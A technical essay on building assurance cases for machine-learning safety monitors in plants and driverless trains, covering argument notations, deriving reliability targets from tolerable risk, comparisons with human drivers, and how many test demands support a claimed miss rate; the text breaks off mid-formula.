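# Assurance cases for AI monitoring functions: from test evidence and human factors to reliability goals

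## Assurance cases and AI monitoring functions

An assurance case is a documented argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system has some property people depend on. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Nuclear operators, offshore oil companies and railways write such cases for the regulators and assessors who decide whether an installation may run. An AI monitoring function, or monitor, is a machine-learning component that watches a system or its surroundings and reports a dangerous condition, such as a person too close to a machine or a leak in a cooling circuit. Assurance practice is difficult to apply to monitors because it developed around equipment whose designers could write down in advance what each part should do, and nobody can do that completely for a monitor.

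### What an assurance case contains

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, 2025), the field's international vocabulary standard, defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that provides "a convincing and sound argument for a claim", based on tangible evidence and tied to a stated context. "Sound" is used here as in logic, where a sound argument has true premises that guarantee its conclusion. The earlier definition, quoted in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian et al., 2024), required only an artefact "created to support the contention" that the top-level claim holds. Taken literally, the new wording means that a document with one false premise is not an assurance case. No author can be certain of every premise, so it makes more sense to read soundness as the standard by which reviewers judge the document.

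A claim is a true-or-false statement about a well-defined property. Under the standard, it must limit both the values that property may take and the uncertainty about them, for a given period and under given conditions. "The people detector is safe" meets almost none of these requirements. "For two years after installation, in the press hall, the detector overlooks no more than a stated fraction of the people who enter the danger zone, with 95% confidence" comes close, provided the fraction is given a value.

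Evidence is the data from tests, inspections, simulations or audits that the argument refers to. The argument explains why those data bear on the claim, which test reports alone do not do. An article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, gives the example of a product that is safe only if its electrical hazard is under control. That requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. Each premise becomes the claim for the next step, until a document or test result can support the claim directly.

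An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers. The camera works only if workers' body heat shows through what they are wearing. Once written down, this assumption can become a rule for the site, which may have to restrict what people wear near the machine.

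Engineers commonly draw these arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s and is now defined in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by a group within the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). The other notation comes from the London safety consultancy Adelard, which describes it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. Here is an invented fragment of an argument for an infrared people detector, in both notations.

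| Text in the box | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The detector overlooks no more than the permitted share of people entering the danger zone | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| Argue separately for each kind of work clothing allowed on site | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| The detector overlooks no more than the permitted share of people in winter jackets | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| Report of the winter-jacket trials | Solution (circle) | Evidence |

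Each box depends on the one below it, which GSN shows with a solid-headed downward arrow called SupportedBy. In GSN, the assumption that nobody enters the zone in heat-reflecting clothing would go in an oval marked with an A and joined to the strategy by a hollow-headed arrow. In CAE, the author can write it into the claim as context. GSN is also slightly stricter because it doesn't permit a link from a strategy straight to a solution, so the author must state what the trials show before citing them, whereas CAE lets evidence support an argument directly. Otherwise the two notations are nearly equivalent, and Adelard explains GSN's strategy and solution with the same examples it uses for CAE's argument and evidence.

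The fragment is incomplete because the top claim follows only if a claim like the one about winter jackets holds for every other kind of clothing on site. GSN uses a small hollow diamond to mark branches that the author has left undeveloped, but neither notation can show that a branch is missing. SCSC warns that using GSN does not make an argument true. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), the part of the international standard that covers the structure of assurance cases, sets no requirements on the quality of what goes in the boxes.

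### Why industries took them up

Regulators came to require safety cases mostly because of accidents. *Safety cases*, a paper on their history in Britain and Europe, recounts that the idea had been around for some time, particularly in the nuclear field. Barrell (1992), then head of the British offshore safety regulator, observed that it often takes a major accident to make industry and legislators look at the gaps in their rules, and pointed to the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant. For the offshore industry, that accident was the fire on the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988, which killed 167 people. The Cullen Inquiry made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, quote the first, which was that regulations should oblige every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Britain brought in such regulations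 in 1992. Hopkins, in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, relates that after the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, a US presidential commission found fault with a regime that prescribed rules and recommended something similar to the British approach.

Safety cases are attractive because, unlike rulebooks, they require the operator to explain why a particular installation is safe. KAN adds that assurance cases suit technologies with too short a safety record for settled rules to exist, a reason that matters more for machine learning. However, after reviewing practice in six UK industries, Sujan (2016) argues that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to lay out their risks than to prove to a regulator that safety is acceptable.

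### What an AI monitoring function does

On a driverless regional train, software has to detect obstacles on the line, such as fallen trees, and make the train brake. The German research project safe.trAIn set out to build a safety case for such a train on open track. Within that project, Schnitzer and colleagues examine a component that identifies which pixels of a camera image show the rails. An obstacle detector needs that information to tell a tree on the line from a tree beside it.

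In a power plant, an AI monitor usually provides advice to an operator, who decides what to do. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, discusses systems that highlight unusual values to operators and systems that monitor for leaks.

The third kind is the detection of people near machines. The traditional device is a light barrier, which stops the machine when someone breaks the beam. Adler and Klaes explain that manufacturers want more than this because a robot arm that works beside people gets little done if it must stay slow and weak at all times to be harmless. If a monitor reports when someone is near, the arm can run fast the rest of the time, but safety then depends on the report.

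All three are meant to respond to demands, which are occasions when a dangerous condition exists and the monitor should report it. A miss is a demand that the monitor fails to report, and a false alarm is a report when no dangerous condition exists. One person walking through a danger zone may appear in a hundred camera frames but counts as one demand, so a single misread frame is not necessarily a miss. The monitor is useful only if a person or device, such as an operator, a brake or a motor controller, acts on its output. The monitor and that person or device together form the alarm path.

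The monitor's operating domain is the set of conditions under which it is meant to work, such as plant states, weather and lighting. Its operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs within that domain. Adelard puts both under the term "operational design domain", but the distinction matters because two plants can have the same operating domain and different operational profiles. For example, one plant may run at steady power all year while the other starts up and shuts down every day. If the monitor is weaker during start-up, it will miss more at the second plant.

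A runtime check is a different component that watches the monitor's inputs, internal state or outputs and intervenes when the monitor can no longer be trusted. A simple example is a light sensor that stops a robot when the hall gets too dark for the people detector. The sensor does not detect people. The literature often calls runtime checks monitors too, which can cause confusion.

### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

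Conventional software assurance starts from a complete specification. Engineers write down what the software must do for every input, trace each requirement through the design into the code, and treat any departure as a fault to remove. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that the classical safety case also depends on precise specifications, as well as on hazards that analysts can list systematically and components whose behaviour they understand.

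A monitor has no complete specification. Adelard argues that if somebody could state a rule for the right answer on every possible input, a programmer could probably implement it and machine learning would be unnecessary. So the written requirement stays at the level of "identify humans in the image", and thousands of labelled examples supply the detail. In effect the training data are the specification, and they can be wrong without anybody noticing. If nobody in the training images is crouching, the data don't specify how to classify crouching people, whatever the engineers intended.

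Schnitzer and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between what a system should do and what its developers have managed to specify. They trace it to two causes. First, a neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters that no developer chose individually and no one can interpret. Second, the network's operating environment is too varied to describe adequately, since even the right level of detail for such a description is an open research question. Better tools for looking inside networks would help only with the first cause.

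Learned models also cannot be repaired in the way ordinary software is. A programmer can correct a fault in ordinary code and show with reasonable effort that the rest still works. Correcting a fault in a learned model requires changing the data or the training to produce a new model, which may behave differently on any input, including those the old one handled well. According to Adelard, even the order of the training data can make a significant difference.

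The kinds of failure a monitor can have are easy to list. If its only outputs are "alarm" and "no alarm", it can miss or raise a false alarm. But nobody can list the inputs that will cause these failures. Testers of ordinary software use boundary values. If a program must react at 80 degrees, they test it at 79, 80 and 81 and infer how it behaves at other temperatures. This works because they know how the program behaves between the tested points. Learned models have failed far from any boundary that a tester would think to try. Strictly speaking, the failures of a model that no longer changes are systematic, since the same input gives the same error each time. But because those inputs are impossible in practice to describe beforehand, Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as random. Much of the evidence that design analysis provides for other systems then has to come from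 statistics.

Functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 assign a safety function an integrity level according to the risk, then list in tables the development measures that each level calls for. Instead of adding general tables for machine learning, Adler and Klaes propose using an assurance case to argue that the measures chosen for a particular system are enough for that system. They object that the standards never state how effective the measures for ordinary software are, so there is nothing against which to calibrate new ones. They also doubt that learned models could reach the upper levels. The most demanding level allows one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 demands, while they estimate that common classifiers get between one input in ten and one in a thousand wrong. The comparison is rough because errors per input are not the same as failures per demand, but the gap is large.

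Some criticisms of AI apply less strongly to a monitor with one task and a fixed model. Lee and colleagues write mainly about generative models, whose abilities are discovered after training and whose suppliers may update them without notice. Adelard mostly assumes a fixed model, because a system that keeps learning in service would probably be infeasible to justify. The specification gap remains, however, because the difficulty of defining a condition such as "looks like the start of a leak" comes from the task, not the size of the model.

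### The plant alarm example

Suppose a chemical plant uses a cooling circuit to remove the heat from a process. Occasionally the cooling begins to fail because a pump wears or a valve sticks. This is the dangerous condition, and each occurrence is one demand.

A learned monitor reads the plant's temperatures, pressures, flows and pump vibration, and raises an alarm in the control room when the pattern looks like the start of a cooling failure. The plant's engineers trained the model on past operating records and froze it before installation. After an alarm, the operator has ten minutes to find out what is wrong and either restore the cooling or bring the process to a safe condition. If the monitor misses the failure, or the operator doesn't succeed in time, the temperature keeps rising until it reaches a set limit and a conventional automatic trip shuts the process down. The trip uses no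 machine learning and only compares the measured temperature with the limit.

An accident therefore requires a demand on which both the alarm path and the trip fail. The alarm path can fail at the monitor or at the operator, so even a monitor that never missed a fault would not help if the operator was away from the desk. False alarms don't cause accidents directly, since the operator only spends some minutes looking for a fault that isn't there. But Adelard points out that operators may come to ignore a sensor that often raises false alarms, even when an alarm is genuine.

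The plant's owner wants to claim that accidents from cooling failures will be acceptably rare. That claim covers the monitor, the operator and the trip together, so how good the monitor has to be depends on how much the owner can rely on the other two.

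## Turning a safety target into a reliability goal for the monitor

A safety target limits harm, for instance how often an accident may happen. A development team can't test a monitor against that target, so it needs a figure for the monitor itself, such as the share of demands the monitor may miss. Engineers get this figure by working backwards from the tolerable rate of harm through everything that has to go wrong before someone gets hurt. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in choosing its inputs.

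### From tolerable harm to an allowance

The calculation deals with one hazard at a time. In the plant alarm example, the hazard is an accident that follows a cooling failure. Suppose the owner is allowed at most one such accident in 10,000 years. If a tank leak or a dust explosion could also kill people at the plant, each needs its own allowance, and all the allowances together must stay within what is tolerable for the site.

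The demand rate, which is how often cooling begins to fail, is about once a year. If every unstopped failure led to an accident, the plant would have about one accident a year without safeguards. The safeguards together must therefore stop all but one failure in 10,000 to meet the safety target.

The automatic trip provides part of the protection and fails on 1 demand in 100. A figure like that can come from how often the trip breaks and how often technicians test it. Suppose it breaks unnoticed about once in 50 years and they test it every year. Each breakdown then lasts half a year on average before they find it, so the trip is out of action for half a year in every 50, or 1% of the time.

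The alarm path gets what remains:

1/10,000 accidents per year ÷ (1 demand per year × 1/100 trip failures per demand) = 1/100

The alarm path may therefore fail on at most 1 demand in 100. The division assumes that the alarm path and the trip fail independently, which would be wrong if both relied on the same temperature sensor. The limit covers the operator's failures as well as the monitor's, so the monitor's own limit must be lower. If the operator mishandled 1 genuine alarm in 100, the monitor would have to catch every fault.

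The result depends heavily on the plant. With five cooling failures a year, the allowance shrinks to 1 in 500. With a trip that fails on 1 demand in 50, it is 1 in 200, and with no trip it is 1 in 10,000. None of these changes involves the monitor, so a supplier who calls a monitor "reliable enough" has to specify the plant.

The allowance also doesn't limit false alarms, so a monitor that sounded its alarm all day would meet it by never missing a demand. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for a driverless train, alongside recognising obstacles and people. The plant's owner likewise needs a separate limit on false alarms.

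### Failures per demand and failures per hour

The figure of 1 in 100 is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed. This measure suits functions that are rarely needed. On a press that closes every minute, a broken guard is needed almost at once, so the danger depends on how often the guard breaks. For functions like this, engineers use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

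IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, separates low-demand from high-demand safety functions at one demand a year. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and sets a permitted range for the probability or frequency of failure at each level.

| Level | Up to one demand a year: probability of failure on demand | More frequent or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
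|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, so they nearly agree when there is one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails on 1 demand in 100 leaves one demand unprotected per century, or about 10⁻⁶ per hour.

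The plant's allowance of exactly 1 in 100 falls on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Strictly, it belongs to SIL 1, because SIL 2 requires better than 1 in 100. SIL 2 also requires stricter development measures.

### Three ways to choose the target

One way to set the once-in-10,000-years figure is to start from an absolute tolerable rate, a ceiling that applies whatever the technology. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that a worker's yearly risk of death from work should not exceed 1 in 1,000, and that the limit for a member of the public should be 1 in 10,000. These limits are for the risk to one person, whereas the plant's target is an accident rate, so an analyst converting between them has to estimate how many people are nearby and how likely each is to die in an accident.

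The German project ATO-RISK derived maximum tolerable failure rates for driverless trains. In *Risk Analysis for Automatic Train Operation*, Braband, Kinas and colleagues (2023) report that Germany had too little data for a fully quantitative analysis, so the project used a scoring matrix from a German standard. Analysts assigned each possible failure to an accident class, gave credit for existing barriers, and read off a tolerable number of failures per hour. Earlier work had checked the accident classes against Deutsche Bahn's accident database. The team then compared the results with estimates from other methods and accepted differences of up to a factor of ten, given the complexity of the models. That tolerance is reasonable given the data, but an integrity level also spans a factor of ten.

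Calculating a ceiling first requires deciding whose safety it covers. German law forbids people to walk on the tracks. ATO-RISK concluded that for trespassers and people attempting suicide, the law keeps the risk acceptable, so the detector needs no numerical target for them, only the best detection possible. Children, people with disabilities and anyone who has slipped down a bank do require a risk analysis. A camera image doesn't show why a person is on the track, so the same image could count as a demand or not, depending on how the person got there.

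The people who design the system also need to know the derived ceiling. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) identifies requirements for the main modules of automated train operation. Its analysts warn that somebody still has to work these requirements into the system specification, and they don't know whether anyone has planned the task or the staff for it.

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is a legal test used in Britain that goes back to a 1949 court case about a collapse in a coal mine. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Meeting a ceiling on risk is therefore not enough if a cheap improvement is still available.

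Suppose the plant's owner could halve the alarm path's failures, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Accidents would fall from one in 10,000 years to one in 20,000, so over a 20-year life the plant would avoid a thousandth of an accident. If an accident would do £50 million of harm, that is worth £50,000. The owner would have to make the improvement if it cost £10,000 and could probably refuse if it cost £5 million. At £100,000 the answer is unclear, because British law sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit for "grossly disproportionate". For a learned monitor, the improvement would often mean collecting more data and retraining. That can cost little, but retraining produces a new model, so the owner can't simply assume that failures will halve.

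The developers can't get a figure from ALARP at the start, because it depends on which improvements turn out to be available and what they cost. British regulators therefore combine ALARP with ceilings on risk. Risks above the ceiling are unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances, and the duty to reduce risks still applies below it.

A third approach requires the new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces. EU railway law allows this. For a significant change, a railway may follow recognised rules, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad find no generally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning. They also consider existing driverless metros too different to serve as a comparison for most purposes, because they run in protected surroundings. On open track, the obvious comparison is with the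 human driver.

Comparing the monitor with human drivers is attractive because the public already accepts the risk of trains with drivers. But the comparison requires knowing how well drivers do the task, and it could lock in a poor standard if they turn out to be bad at it.

### "Overall as good as driver"

The safe.trAIn project adopted this approach for its driverless regional train. In a keynote on the project, Zeller (2025) gives the safety target as "overall as good as driver" and translates it into a 1% probability of failure on demand.

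In the project's final report, *safe.trAIn*, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write that regional trains meet dangerous obstacles less than once a year, so the project chose a figure per demand. Its safety experts derived the 1% from event trees, diagrams that start with an obstacle on the line and branch at each later event that may or may not prevent harm. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß equate the 1% with SIL 2 (in the IEC 61508 table it is the border with SIL 1) and add that ATO-RISK had arrived at the same level. So the number came from a risk analysis, although the project described its target as driver equivalence. Thomas and Conrad also list it under explicit risk estimation.

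For the developers, the project expressed the 1% as recall, the share of real obstacles that the detector reports:

recall = obstacles detected ÷ (obstacles detected + obstacles missed)

The probability of failure on demand is then 1 minus recall. If a test contains 1,000 obstacles and the detector reports 990, recall is 99%, which just meets the target.

The two quantities are equal only if the testers count obstacles rather than camera frames, and count a detection as a miss when it comes too late for the train to react. Zeller specifies that testers should judge hits and misses against the definition of the safety function, which allows this rule for late detections. The obstacles in the test also have to resemble those on the line, since a detector can reach 99% on easy ones.

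Even a detector that meets the target will miss obstacles if the fleet is large. If 140 trains each meet one dangerous obstacle a year, a 1% failure rate means about 1.4 missed obstacles a year. We would need to know what today's drivers miss to judge whether the detector is as good as they are.

### How well drivers detect obstacles

Published estimates of driver performance differ enormously, mainly because they measure different things.

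ATO-RISK used human reliability analysis, in which an analyst classifies a task and looks up or calculates an error probability. For a clearly recognisable obstacle, an older German method by Hinzen gives 2 driver errors in 1,000. Braband and colleagues halved this to 1 in 1,000 because Hinzen had deliberately set his figures high. High figures are cautious when an analyst is deciding how far to rely on a driver, but they make the standard too lax when a machine is judged against the driver.

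The team also used RARA, a British method that starts from a basic error rate for a simple response to a warning and raises it for conditions such as very little time, no independent supervision and shift work. The result was 3 to 9 errors in 1,000. For objects that are not clearly obstacles, RARA gave error probabilities of up to 1 (certain failure), while Hinzen's method gave figures up to 100 times lower. Braband and colleagues trust RARA more here because Hinzen's method largely leaves out perception.

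Accident records give a much bleaker picture. They are hard to interpret because railways record collisions but not most of the occasions when a driver stops in time. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, using two years of data from one European region. They assumed that obstacles are equally common everywhere and at all hours, and that no driver can see far enough to stop at night or in a curve. Under these assumptions, every obstacle met at night or in a curve ends in a recorded accident, so those accidents can be used to estimate how common obstacles are.

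Lahneche and colleagues estimate that 41.6% of train running takes place by day on straight track, but only 33.7% of the 611 usable accident records come from those conditions. Relative to the amount of running, accidents are 28% rarer there than at night or in curves. They attribute this difference to the drivers, and so estimate that drivers avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility, with an interval of 16% to 40%, and about 12% over all conditions.

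The estimate is probably too low in one respect. The threshold for a curve was a radius of 10 kilometres, and a bend that gentle barely limits the view in open country. If drivers do sometimes stop in time in curves or at night, obstacles are more common than the calculation assumes, and drivers avoid more of them. The records also include thrown stones, which braking can't prevent. But if animals are on the track more often at night, the method overestimates how many collisions drivers avoid. It also leaves out late braking, which makes a collision less severe without preventing it.

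Still, a low figure is plausible given how far drivers can see. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects published detection distances. In German field experiments, drivers typically noticed a person at 240 metres by day, or at 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket. At night the distance was under 60 metres, with or without the jacket. In Russian experiments, the average was 323 metres for an adult-sized dummy and 186 metres for a child-sized one. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 390 metres to stop, so many drivers who see a person on the track and react perfectly will still hit them.

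The table shows what recall a detector would need to match each estimate, if each were taken at face value.

| Estimate | Driver fails on | Recall needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Braband and colleagues, RARA method, clearly recognisable obstacle | 0.3% to 0.9% | 99.1% to 99.7% |
| Lahneche and colleagues, good visibility | 60% to 84% | 16% to 40% |
| Lahneche and colleagues, all conditions | about 88% | about 12% |

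The safe.trAIn target of 99% is slightly easier than the figure in the first row and far harder than those in the other two, but the rows measure different abilities. The first covers a driver's response to an obstacle already in plain view. The others count collisions, including those in which the train could not have stopped no matter who was watching. Recall depends on how far away the detector must recognise an obstacle, so a team could make the target easier by setting a short required distance and then comparing its recall with the collision figures. A claim that a detector is "as good as the driver" therefore means little unless it specifies the distance, the visibility and the obstacle.

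Experiments could settle this better than accident records, but the rarity of obstacles limits them too. Tagiew and Balaji describe a public dataset of 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers had to sound the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, on or near a straight track. On one route they met eight cubes in about half an hour. A driver on a regional line may go a year before meeting a dangerous obstacle, and nobody stays as alert for a year as in a half-hour experiment with frequent cubes. The participants also knew that they wouldn't hit anything and didn't need to brake. The published data don't include how many cubes the drivers missed, which is needed to set a recall target. Tagiew and Balaji point out this gap and suggest filling it from the raw data or with more experiments.

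The German standards body DIN has since published a specification that lists the driver's functions, metrics for each and sample measurements. The specification sets no safety requirements, so someone still has to turn the measurements into a target.

### Can a learned component have an integrity level?

Many safety engineers object, with good reason, to the idea of a "SIL 2 monitor". Integrity levels were designed for hardware that fails at random and for software that people write under a controlled process, and a learned model is neither.

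In the plant example, testing the hardware trip every six months instead of every year halves its probability of failure on demand, because breakdowns go unnoticed for half as long. Testing the frozen monitor twice as often would not reduce its probability of failure, because it misses a fault due to what the sensor readings look like, not because something has broken since the last test.

For conventional software, the standards rely on development measures instead of a failure rate, and Thomas and Conrad explain why several of these measures don't work for a learned model. Nobody can interpret the model's parameters, so engineers can't trace requirements to them or review them for mistakes. Testers of conventional software check how much of the code their tests have run, because code that hasn't been run may hide unwanted behaviour. A neural network runs nearly the same code for every input,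 so a test with a single random image can score highly on this check while revealing almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

A detector with 99% recall may therefore meet the numerical target for an integrity level without meeting the level's other requirements. Meller and colleagues reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources, and for most of them found too little experience to recommend how to apply them at a given level. They report that EN 50716, the current European standard for railway software, expressly recommends against using AI, whereas Thomas and Conrad say it mentions AI without giving guidance. As Zeller says, no standard contains a generally accepted method for producing AI that fulfils an integrity level.

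The reply is that a level applies to a whole safety function, and a learned model is only one part of it. Thomas and Conrad think that a model developed with great care might reach the lowest level or something just below. To reach a higher level, designers would add other parts, such as a conventional detector alongside the learned one, or a check of the model's output against a map. Meller and colleagues add that the aims behind the railway standards still make sense for AI: avoiding faults in development, finding them in testing and controlling them in operation. Their project kept EN 50129, the railway standard for safety-related electronic systems, and added newer methods where the old ones didn't work. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, move further away from the tables. Like Adler and Klaes, they want an argument about the particular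 system instead, with claims precise enough to measure.

This reply works for SIL 2 as a target, since a railway can require obstacle detection as a whole to perform at that level, but it is weaker as evidence that anyone can meet the target. The safe.trAIn project set out to produce only the concept of a safety case, not a complete one. Braband and colleagues say that reliability thresholds for AI have to be worked out case by case, using a representative set of test cases that covers every relevant situation. It is hard to show that a set meets these requirements, and extra detectors help only to the extent that they don't fail together.

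The plant's owner can avoid part of the dispute by not giving the monitor a level. The alarm path as a whole must fail on no more than 1 in 100 cooling failures, at this plant and with this trip. The monitor's share of that limit has to be based on evidence about the monitor, starting with how many faults it misses in tests.

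## What test results show about the failure rate

The plant's alarm path may fail on at most 1 cooling failure in 100. If the owner splits this limit equally between the operator and the monitor, the monitor may miss at most 1 demand in 200, or 0.5%. Testing can support the claim that the monitor meets this limit but can't prove it, because a poor monitor can pass by chance. One that misses 1 demand in 50 has a 36% chance of getting through a test of 50 demands without a miss.

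### How many demands a test needs

To find out how long the test must be, assume that the monitor is just too unreliable and calculate how likely it is to pass anyway. If it misses each demand with probability p, it reports one demand with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses α, the highest acceptable risk of passing a monitor that bad, and runs enough demands that

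(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Suppose a tester wants to claim with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) that a monitor's miss rate is below 0.5% (p = 0.005). The formula gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 = 597.6, so the test needs 598 demands, and the monitor must report all of them.

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, a quick estimate of the number of demands needed is 3 divided by p. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, which the plant's alarm path would have to meet without an automatic trip, that gives about 30,000 demands. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same rule for self-driving cars and show that the 3 becomes 9.2 at 99.99% confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% therefore makes the test about three times longer, while tightening the limit from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000 makes it 50 times longer.

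The 95% means that a monitor whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 1 time in 20. The probability that a monitor that has passed is good enough also depends on how good such monitors usually are, so it may not be 95%. For example, if a supplier made only bad monitors, every one that passed would be bad.

A miss during the test doesn't rule out the claim, but it makes the test longer. The probability of at most one miss in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and for p = 0.005 it falls to 5% at 947 demands. The table gives the number of demands needed at 95% confidence.

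| Limit on the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| Chance that a monitor five times better than the limit passes | 55% | 76% | 87% |

The last row shows why the shortest test may be a bad choice. A monitor that misses 1 demand in 1,000, five times better than the plant needs, would fail the 598-demand test almost half the time. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives sample sizes that provide a sufficiently good perception system with at least an 80% chance of passing. For the plant, that would mean testing 1,258 demands and allowing up to two misses.

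The team has to choose the number of allowed misses before the test. Suppose it plans to stop at 598 demands if there are no misses and continue to 947 if there is one. A monitor whose miss rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%.

### What counts as one demand

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the demands are independent, meaning that at a given miss rate, the result on one does not affect the chances on another. Video frames of one person crossing a danger zone are not independent, so they count as a single demand. A camera running at 25 frames per second records 598 frames in about 24 seconds, but the detector will probably miss the person in most of them if the person's jacket blends into the wall, and detect the person in most of them if the jacket stands out.

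Gottschalk and colleagues had to decide how far a car must travel before a new frame counts as new evidence. They assumed that frames less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. They call this assumption ad hoc, and it can't be applied to a fixed camera in a press hall, where the view may not change for hours.

Ignoring correlation between test results can cause unlimited error. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with a separate parameter for the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A system that fails on slightly more than 1 demand in 10,000 then has just under a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

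They say independence is a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings return to their normal state in between. Cooling failures a year apart probably meet these conditions, but test runs built from plant records may not be independent. Suppose the developers have records of 20 real cooling failures and replay each one 30 times with different sensor noise. If the monitor's success depends mainly on the type of fault and hardly on the noise, the 600 runs provide little more evidence than 20 independent demands would. With no misses, 20 demands support a miss rate below 14%, far from the 0.5% that the owner needs.

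Salako and Zhao explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that a single test case can be a whole sequence of inputs when the software receives readings over time. At the plant, the sequence would run from the first sign of a fault to the last moment when an alarm would still leave the operator ten minutes. The monitor passes if it raises the alarm at any point in the sequence, and the tester counts the whole sequence as one result.

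### Choosing a model on the test set

The bound also assumes that the developers fixed the monitor before they saw the test results. Suppose they train 20 candidate models, run them all on the same 598 demands and install one that misses nothing. If every candidate has a true miss rate of exactly 0.5%, each has a 5% chance of missing nothing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one missed nothing would be 64%. Real candidates tend to miss the same demands, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

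A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of candidates. Gottschalk and colleagues use it when several networks must all pass their tests. With 20 candidates, α falls to 0.25% and the test grows to 1,196 demands. The correction works only if the developers choose the candidates before testing. If they study the misses and retrain the model to avoid them, the test set has become part of the training data, and they need new demands to test the retrained model.

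Tuning the alarm settings can cause the same problem. A team might adjust the alarm threshold, how long a reading must stay above it, and the weight given to each sensor until the test shows no misses. With enough settings, the team could get this result on almost any test set.

Moving a single threshold is an exception. Suppose the monitor scores each demand, and the team sets the threshold at the lowest score among the 598 test demands. The true miss rate can exceed 0.5% only if none of the 598 came from the lowest-scoring 0.5% of all demands. The probability of that is 0.995⁵⁹⁸, just under 5%, so the bound on misses still holds. But a lower threshold produces more false alarms, so the team has to measure the false alarm rate again.

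Repairs raise a similar problem in conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Retraining produces a new model, so the demands that the old model handled correctly can't simply be counted as evidence for the new one.

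### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set out the limits of test evidence for systems such as flight controls, which must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

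Butler and Finelli also checked whether debugging could shorten the testing time. Using data from six experimental programs, they plotted how the failure rate fell with each fault removed and extrapolated to predict the rate after further repairs. Even if the trend continued, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. It would take this long because faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures.

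Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a period of perfect operation shows about the future. For an assessor with no other knowledge of a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

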